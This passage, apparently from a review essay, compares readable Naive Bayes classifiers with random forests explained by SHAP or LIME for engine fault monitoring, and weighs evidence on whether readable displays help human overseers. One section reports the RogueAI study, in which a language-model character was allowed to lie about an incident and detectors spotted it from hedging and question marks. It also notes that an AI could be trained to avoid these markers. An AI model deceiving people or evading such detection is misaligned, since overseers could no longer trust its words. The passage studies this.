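SHAP's low score is probably due in part to how the study measured it. Shapley values subtract each feature's average contribution, but the study's true weights do not. In the logistic regressions, standardizing the numerical features made their average contributions zero, so the subtraction changed nothing for them. In Naive Bayes, the average is generally not zero. On the diabetes data, where all the features are numerical, SHAP's correlation was 0.86 for logistic regression but only 0.47 for Naive Bayes.

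Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested explainers on models that add up separate functions of the features, using data on house prices, criminal reoffending and credit. SHAP's error was at most 0.003, where 0 is perfect, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95. On 2,000 artificial models, however, every explainer got worse as the number of features and interactions grew, and a forest is likely to contain many interactions.

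A more recent test also favors SHAP. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied KernelSHAP and LIME to a readable model with known feature importances. As the number of explained cases increased, KernelSHAP's agreement with the true ranking rose from 0.72 to 0.87, while LIME's stayed at about 0.63. Only about six of LIME's ten most important features were among the true top ten.

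A forest has no true weights to check an explanation against, so the tests have to be indirect. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) removed the five features that SHAP ranked highest. This changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points over six models, compared with 4.7 points for five random features. Removing LIME's top five changed them by 16.3 points. Both methods therefore find features that the models use, though the test doesn't show whether they get the size or direction of each effect right.

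Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to rebuild models from their explanations. They averaged each feature's SHAP values into a curve and added up the curves to predict the model's output for new cases. Even with the curves weighted for the best fit, this reproduced only 86 percent of the variation in the outputs of random forests. The curves leave out interactions between features, so better estimates of the curves can't recover them. For a yes/no indicator, a curve has just two values, so summarizing an engine forest this way would give a table of weights like the one Naive Bayes already provides, except that it would only approximate the forest's output.

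The size of a SHAP value also depends on how the data is prepared. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a forest of 200 trees to predict income from census data, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age group without retraining the forest. Depending on the grouping, the predicted class changed for 0.8 to 5.8 percent of the 120 people studied. For 45 to 94 percent, the predicted class stayed the same but the SHAP value for age changed by more than its normal variation between runs. The ranking of the features changed little, so an operator could rely on the ranking more than on the SHAP values themselves. Between repeated runs, LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's.

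A more basic objection applies to Shapley values even when they are calculated accurately. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) summarizes constructed examples in which they give importance to irrelevant features and none to relevant ones. Here, a feature is relevant if it belongs to a minimal set that guarantees the prediction. In the radio station example, liking the third station belonged to no such set, yet it lowered the probability of the label. Shapley values and minimal sets therefore measure partly different things, and a display should state which method it uses.

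### Should high-stakes decisions use only readable models?

The best-known argument for using only readable models is by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it, and that any other explanation is sometimes wrong without the user being able to tell when. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the features are meaningful. Based on their tests, Carmichael and Scheirer also recommend readable models over explanations added afterwards.

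The philosopher Alex John London argued the opposite in the same year, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors often use treatments that work for reasons nobody fully understands, and careful testing justifies this. By the same reasoning, a well-tested black box may be preferable to a readable model that makes more mistakes, because those mistakes harm patients and passengers whether or not anyone can explain them.

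The measured loss of accuracy from using a readable model varies. Selbæk and Hammer report an average AUC of 0.917 for four kinds of black box, including random forests, and 0.883 for a plain linear model. A model that adds up one smooth curve per feature is still readable and reached 0.900, halfway between the two. In the engine experiments by Rabenoro and colleagues, Naive Bayes was less accurate than the random forest by enough to matter. But the signals were simulated, and Naive Bayes was the only readable method compared with the forest, so the experiments don't show that every readable model would be less accurate.

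Rudin's argument about unfaithful explanations is the stronger of her two for engine monitoring, because operators have to justify a costly recommendation for a particular engine. London's argument would carry more weight if a forest kept its advantage on real engines without raising more false alarms than operators could handle. A manufacturer could run both classifiers and have the operator look more closely when their results differ, since dependent indicators may be causing the difference.

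### Readable rivals to Naive Bayes

Logistic regression, like Naive Bayes, adds up one weight per indicator. For two classes $k$ and $l$, its formula is

$$\ln\frac{P(k\mid x)}{P(l\mid x)}=b_0+\sum_j b_j x_j.$$

Naive Bayes with yes/no indicators can be written in the same form as logistic regression. The coefficient $b_j$ is the indicator's weight of evidence when on minus its weight when off, and the intercept $b_0$ combines the prior with all the "off" weights. The two methods differ only in how they set these values. Naive Bayes calculates each weight from that indicator's own frequencies, while logistic regression chooses all the weights together to make its probabilities fit the training data as well as possible.

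The nested example, with its strict and lenient indicators, shows the difference. With equal priors, the weights for a jump are:

| Term | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Both off ($b_0$) | −3.96 | −2.36 |
| Lenient indicator on | +4.18 | +2.21 |
| Strict indicator on | +5.98 | +4.54 |

Logistic regression gives the true ratio in all three possible states. For example, when only the lenient indicator is on, its sum is −0.15 (odds of 0.86 to 1), while the Naive Bayes sum is +0.22 (1.24 to 1). However, logistic regression can't detect the mismatch between fuel flow and temperature, because both weights would be zero. An engineer would have to add an indicator for the combination, as with Naive Bayes.

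In the clinical comparison, the joint fit made little difference. Logistic regression had an AUC of 0.85 on complete diabetes records, against 0.83 for Naive Bayes, and 0.986 against 0.984 on breast cancer. Neither difference was significant. On heart disease, its AUC was slightly lower than that of Naive Bayes, at 0.911 to 0.918. The paper also lists a value of 0.840, which is probably a misprint, since it reports no significant difference from 0.921. However, AUC measures ranking, and double counting damages the probabilities more than the ranking.

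A point score rounds the weights to small whole numbers that a person can add without a calculator. In the nested example, the strict indicator's weight is about twice the lenient one's, so the strict indicator could be worth two points and the lenient one point. The possible totals are 0, 1 and 3, and each point multiplies the odds of a jump by about nine. Giving every indicator one point turns the score into a majority vote. Rabenoro and colleagues call this probably the simplest possible rule, but say it requires a very careful choice of indicators.

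Additive boosted models build one curve per feature from many small trees, each of which uses only that feature. They are most useful with the original measurements, because a curve can show how risk rises with glucose instead of jumping at 127. With yes/no indicators, each curve has only two values and the model has the same form as logistic regression. It can go beyond that form by including a few pairs of indicators, each with a table of four values. One table would be enough for the fuel and temperature mismatch. But 23 indicators form 253 pairs, so the model stays readable only if it includes very few of them.

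All these methods fit their parameters jointly, which makes the individual parameters harder to interpret. For the same engines, the strict indicator's weight is 4.54 when the lenient indicator is in the model and 5.98 when it isn't. When indicators are near-copies of each other, a joint fit can even give a negative weight to one that is more common in faulty engines. An operator could easily mistake that indicator for a sign of health.

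Naive Bayes avoids this because each entry in its table is a frequency that doesn't depend on which other indicators are in use. If a sensor fails, the program can leave out its factors without changing the rest. To add a new kind of fault, engineers count how often each indicator is on for examples of that fault and add a column. With a jointly fitted model, they would normally have to refit the weights, using records that show all the indicators together for each engine. Such records don't always exist. In the work on mad cow disease, for example, Kuncheva had only experts' estimates for each sign, which were enough to fill in a Naive Bayes table but not to fit a logistic regression.

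## Whether a readable table improves human oversight

Rabenoro and colleagues accept a classifier less accurate than a random forest because they want to help the operator, not replace them. Their argument amounts to four claims:

1. The operator must be able to reject the classifier's output when it is wrong.
2. To do that, the operator has to see the grounds for the output.
3. The activation table shows those grounds.
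4. Operators who have the table will use it well.

The engine papers did not test any of these claims on operators. Rabenoro and colleagues say their simulations were meant to justify the expense of labeling real engine data. The evidence on how people use such displays comes from other fields, mainly medicine.

### How many errors the operator has to catch

Let $a$ be the classifier's accuracy, $h$ the share of its wrong outputs that the operator puts right, and $f$ the share of its correct outputs that the operator replaces with a wrong answer. Together, the operator and the classifier are right in a share

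$$a(1-f)+(1-a)h$$

of cases. This is better than the classifier alone only if $h/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$.

With 23 indicators, Naive Bayes classified 89.1 percent of the test signals in set A correctly. An operator who reviews its outputs therefore raises accuracy only if $h$, the share of errors they correct, is more than about eight times $f$, the share of correct outputs they spoil. An operator who corrects half of the errors but spoils 10 percent of the correct outputs lowers accuracy to 85.6 percent. If the operator spoils only 2 percent, accuracy rises to 92.8 percent.

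That is still below the 93.5 percent that the forest reached alone. To match the forest, an operator who spoils 2 percent of the correct outputs has to put 57 percent of the errors right. An operator could also catch some of the forest's errors by looking at the signal, which would raise the bar further. (These sums treat all errors alike, although a missed fault can cost far more than a false alarm.)

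### The power to overrule

Safran's support staff already have the power to reject an alert. The EU's AI Act requires this power for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

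The article mentions tools for interpreting a system's output, but it does not require a model that people can read, so a random forest with a separate explainer might also comply. The duties for high-risk systems now start in December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 probably doesn't apply directly to engine monitoring, because the Act leaves civil aviation largely to its own safety rules. The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, issued guidance on machine learning in 2024 that defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, in suitable detail and at the right time, on how an application produces its results. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal requirements.

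An activation table would meet only part of that definition, because the operator would also need an explanation of the result for the particular engine.

A language model could also be given the power to overrule the classifier. *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025) describes a system in which a language model checks a Naive Bayes classifier's diagnosis and makes the final decision when the two disagree. On simulated machine faults, the system's accuracy was more than 28 percentage points higher than that of the baseline models. The language model receives charts of the vibration signal as well as the extracted features, so it has evidence that the classifier lacks. But anyone responsible for the result would also have to judge the language model's reasons, which don't reduce to a table of frequencies.

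### What people miss without the numbers

An operator can reject a label without knowing why the classifier chose it, by plotting the signal. For some errors, the plot is a better check than the table. If a sensor is faulty, the indicators may all point to the wrong class, and the table will make that class look well supported, but a plot might show that the readings are physically impossible.

Other errors come from weighing the evidence badly, and here people could use some help. Soltani, Saeidifard and colleagues (2016), in *Correlation between clinicians-assigned weights to findings and their diagnostic odd ratio*, asked physicians at a symposium in Tehran to compare 18 possible signs of heart failure, two at a time, and mark which counted for more. They then compared the physicians' ranking with the diagnostic odds ratio of each sign, which is its likelihood ratio when present divided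 by its likelihood ratio when absent. (The logarithm of this number is the gap between an indicator's "on" and "off" weights.)

The two rankings agreed moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64, but they differed widely on some signs. The physicians ranked alveolar edema, a pattern of fluid on the chest X-ray, first, but it ranks eighth by odds ratio. Its presence favors heart failure by 6 to 1, but only 6 percent of patients with heart failure have it, so its absence is almost no evidence against heart failure. They ranked a third heart sound eighth, although its presence favors heart failure by 11 to 1 and it has the fourth-highest odds ratio.

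Soltani and colleagues also looked separately at signs from the patient's history, the physical examination and the X-ray. They found no significant correlation within any of these groups and concluded that physicians can't weigh such findings accurately. The data are too limited to support that conclusion. Each group contains only five to seven signs, so even a correlation of 0.75 would not have been significant, and only 75 of the 200 physicians returned the questionnaire.

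Experience did not seem to help much. Physicians with more than six years of practice ranked the signs from the patient's history almost exactly as their juniors did. This somewhat supports printing the measured frequencies, since physicians apparently don't learn them just by seeing patients. The study did not test whether the physicians would have made better diagnoses if they had been given the frequencies.

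A game in which people judge AI systems shows a larger gap. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) let visitors to an Italian science festival question two AI characters about an incident such as a stolen password. Both characters ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1, but only one had permission to lie. After asking each up to four questions, the player chose which one to shut off. In 415 completed games, players picked the deceptive AI 56.6 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about five points, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

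The researchers then trained a logistic regression on four surface markers: word count, hedging expressions such as "perhaps", question marks, and ellipses. It identified the deceptive AI in 75.6 percent of the games it was not trained on. Question marks were the most useful marker, because the deceptive AI asked the player 0.36 questions per answer and the truthful one only 0.12. Simply choosing the AI that used fewer words was right 60.8 percent of the time.

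This model uses counts and fits its weights jointly, so it is not a Naive Bayes classifier. But the reported hedging rates could be a row in an activation table. The deceptive AI hedged in 29.8 percent of its answers and the truthful one in 16.6 percent. If only one of them hedges on a question, the odds are about 2.1 to 1 that it is the deceiver. That is weak evidence, though it can add up over several questions.

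The players mostly tested what the characters claimed instead of noticing how they spoke. In 37 percent of the games, the player accused at least one character outright. These players were right 50.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for players who accused no one. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the accusers had already made up their minds, and that an accusation gives the AI a chance to deny it convincingly.

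Nobody showed the players the markers, so we can't tell from the game whether a readable model would have helped them. The logistic regression also had the advantage of learning from hundreds of games with known answers. The game does show that people can overlook the most useful evidence even when all of it is in front of them. A list of markers might help for a while, but developers could train an AI to avoid hedging and asking questions, whereas engine faults do not adapt to the indicators.

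### Can people read the display?

The closest thing to a user test of an activation table is an experiment with a text classifier. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) asked 77 people with little or no programming experience to improve a program that sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. The program used multinomial Naive Bayes, which counts words, and had been trained on only ten messages.

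The program explained its choices to 40 of the participants. Each word had a pair of bars, one per folder, whose heights showed how probable the word was in that folder. Each pair is a row of an activation table in graphical form, except that the probabilities come from word counts. For each message, the program also showed the words that influenced its choice, with larger letters for higher likelihood ratios. A separate chart showed the number of messages in each folder, which determines the prior. The other 37 participants worked without these explanations.

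After half an hour, everyone took a written test. It listed three messages from which a program had supposedly learned, then asked how that program would sort twelve new ones and why. Kulesza and colleagues ignored the predicted folder, which people could guess, and graded only the reason. The average scores, out of 8 for each kind of reason, were:

| Reason for the program's choice | Without explanations | With explanations |
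|---|---|---|
| A word with an obvious link to the topic | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| A word with no obvious link to the topic | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| The sizes of the folders (the prior) | 0.6 | 1.8 |

Nearly all of the clear improvement is in the second row. A program that has seen few messages also picks up words that happen to be more common in one folder, and people can't guess these as they can guess that "hockey" counts toward the hockey folder. Similarly, an engine operator may not guess that the F test comes on for most shifts in the mean as well as for changes in variance.

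The participants who had worked with explanations could also see a similar bar chart during the test. Their high score therefore shows that they could read the chart, but is weaker evidence of what they had learned from using the program. This is still encouraging, because an operator would have the table too.

The last row is more worrying. The program showed the folder sizes in a separate chart, with a note that they were part of the calculation, yet most people in both groups answered none of the questions about them correctly. The difference between 0.6 and 1.8 was not statistically significant. For engines, ignoring the prior can be a serious mistake, because faults are much rarer in a real fleet than in the simulated data.

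*From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) reports similar trouble with priors among ten machine learning practitioners, who were interviewed while they used a display of weights of evidence. The classifier was a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, so a separate model had to estimate the weights from the forest's predictions. Each participant first worked through a tutorial of about 40 minutes.

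Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities, and the participants spent on average a third of their tutorial time on them. Most ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. They could still answer later questions where the priors were relevant, perhaps because the display also showed the final class probabilities.

Some participants also took a negative weight to mean that the feature itself had a negative value, and two gave wrong answers as a result. An operator could similarly take a negative weight to mean that a yes/no indicator is off, but the weight can be positive or negative whether the indicator is on or off. Labels such as "for a jump" and "against a jump" would be safer than plus and minus signs.

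Breaking the explanation into steps worked better. When the display first ruled out some categories and then compared the rest, seven participants correctly explained why the forest had not chosen certain categories. One said it was like a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants who spent longer on the tutorial also tended to give better answers, although this may be because careful people do both.

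The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how the participants would have done with a different display or none. The participants also work with machine learning professionally, while engine operators may know less about probability but know far more about engines and would use the same display for months.

### Do they catch the mistakes?

Someone who can read a display may still accept a wrong output. The text experiment gives only indirect evidence about this, because Kulesza and colleagues measured how good each participant's classifier became, not how many wrong predictions the participant noticed.

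The participants with explanations could drag the bars up or down and add or remove words. On average they made about 61 such changes and put 47 messages into the right folder themselves. The others could only sort messages, and sorted 182. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed messages and false hits, came out as follows:

| Words the classifier could use | Without explanations | With explanations |
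|---|---|---|
| A short selected list | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| All words in the sorted messages | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The people who could see and edit the words built the better classifier when it used a short list of words, but those who had simply sorted more messages did better when it used all the words. Explanations helped most when examples were scarce, as they are for rare engine faults. Only the first group could see and change the probabilities, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing them from the benefit of editing them.

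Operators probably should not edit an engine table in this way, because its entries would then no longer be observed frequencies. They would do better to report the true cause of an alarm, so that engineers can add it to the counts.

The program started with only ten words, partly to avoid overwhelming people. In *Why-oriented end-user debugging of naive Bayes text classification*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2011) had found that users of such a classifier struggled to identify which words to adjust. In the later experiment, going from ten words to 50 did not improve the program's starting accuracy. The engine classifier needs about twice as many rows as the ten-word list, and each row has four entries instead of two.

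*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested whether people notice a readable model's mistakes. Across a set of experiments, about 3,800 people predicted what New York apartments had sold for, with help from a model that used either two or eight features. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result.

People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output than those who could not, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. They were also less likely to notice and correct the model's large mistakes. The researchers attribute this to information overload, because people occupied with the model's numbers may attend less to the apartment's unusual features.

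This is the strongest evidence against the claim that operators will use the table well. The activation table for set A has 92 entries, far more numbers than anyone saw in those experiments. An operator studying the rows could overlook something in the signal that the indicators do not measure. But the participants were members of the public doing a short, low-stakes task, while engine operators are trained to look for anomalies.

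Overconfident posteriors also weaken oversight, because even a careful operator has little reason to recheck a diagnosis with a stated probability of 99.9 percent. A table that shows a dozen U test indicators all on will make the case look even stronger, unless it groups them as versions of one test.

### Doctors with a Bayesian program

Much more experience comes from doctors diagnosing sudden abdominal pain. The cause may be appendicitis, which can require an urgent operation, or something that passes without treatment. Around 1970, a group in Leeds developed a program that used Bayes's theorem to compare a patient's symptoms with those of earlier patients. In its first hospital trial, the program was right for 91.8 percent of 304 patients, compared with 79.6 percent for the most senior doctor who saw each one.

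The doctors did not see the program's answers while they were deciding, so these figures do not show what the two could achieve together. But the doctors' own results improved during the trial. The share of appendixes that burst before surgery fell from 36 to 4 percent, then drifted back toward the old level after the trial closed, which suggests that taking part changed how the doctors worked.

*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a test of the program as an aid in eight centers, with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see the patient was right in 45.6 percent of cases before the program was introduced and 65.3 percent afterwards. The share of patients with appendicitis whose appendix had already burst fell from 23.7 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.20 to 0.92 percent, but this could easily have been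 chance.

Part of the improvement came from doctors giving a diagnosis more often. A missing diagnosis counted as an error, and the share of cases in which the first doctor gave none fell from 14 to 2 percent. The trial also compared an earlier period with a later one, so other changes in the hospitals may have contributed.

In four of the centers, Adams and colleagues gave groups of doctors different kinds of support. All the doctors filled in a structured form that prompted them to record the same findings for every patient. Some could also use the computer, and some received reports on how accurate their own diagnoses had been.

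| Support | Correct first diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None (before the trial) | 45.7% |
| Form | 56.7% |
| Form and computer | 64.8% |
| Form, computer and reports on own accuracy | 68% or more |

The form alone added 11 points, and the computer added another 8. In a statistical analysis of the individual cases, the two contributions were about the same size. Much of the benefit of the "Bayesian" aid therefore came from collecting the evidence systematically, which required no probabilities. Adams and colleagues say it would be "facile" to credit the computer with the entire improvement.

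For engine monitoring, this suggests an easy addition to the table. Before seeing the classifier's label, the operator could note whether the signal's level, spread or slope seems to have changed. This would make the operator look at the signal first and would record any disagreement with the label.

The trial provides less evidence about whether doctors caught the program's errors. Among the 5,739 cases in which someone ran the program and the final diagnosis was known, its most probable diagnosis was right 68.2 percent of the time, close to the doctors' 65.3 percent. The published averages could mean that doctors copied the program most of the time, or that they corrected some of its errors and introduced about as many of their own.

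Adams and colleagues knew there was a danger that doctors might "fall under the spell" of the computer, but believed this had not happened. Their evidence is mainly that the few doctors who disliked the system ignored it, and that the rest seemed to use it responsibly. They do not report how often doctors overruled the computer's diagnosis, either when it was wrong or when it was right.

Of the 76 users who answered a survey, 30 percent said the system took too long when they were busy, and a research assistant often operated the computer for them. An operator with a queue of alarms might skip a 23-row table for the same reason. The table would be quicker to read if it showed only the three or four rows with the largest weights, and the rest on request.

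### An experiment with operators

Researchers can rate trust in a model without asking anyone to use it. Sousa, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Machine learning models' assessment*, compared five ways of predicting the risk of death after an acute heart problem, including Naive Bayes. They scored trust by whether similar patients got the same label, how precise the performance estimate was, and whether the model's ranking of risk factors agreed with clinical evidence. A model could have all of these useful properties and still mislead the doctor who reads its output.

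Testing the activation table itself would not be difficult. The simulated engine signals come with their true classes, so researchers can tell when the classifier is wrong. They could show every operator a plot of the signal and the classifier's label. One group would also see the activation table, another would see a bar chart of weights, and a third would see nothing more. Researchers could then compare how many wrong labels each group corrects and how many correct labels it wrongly changes, the $h$ and $f$ of the formula above.

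To distinguish reliably between a group that corrects 50 percent of the classifier's errors and one that corrects 65 percent, the researchers would need about 170 wrong labels per group. The classifier mislabels about 11 percent of signals, so each group would have to judge more than 1,500 signals. If each operator judged 100, each group would need at least 16 operators. In practice, each group would need more, because one person's judgments tend to resemble each other.

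Adding extra errors would shorten the experiment but also distort it, because operators who see a wrong label every few minutes will trust the classifier less than they would at work. The mix of classes also distorts the experiment. Half of the signals in set A are anomalies, so ignoring the prior would do an operator little harm in the experiment but a great deal in a real fleet.

Some of the signals should contain faults for which the table has no column, such as an oscillation, and some should imitate a broken sensor. If the table draws attention away from the plot, as the apartment experiments suggest it might, its readers would do worse on these signals than the group without it. A fourth group should get only a checklist to fill in before seeing the label, because the form alone gave doctors more than half of the improvement they got from the form and the computer together.
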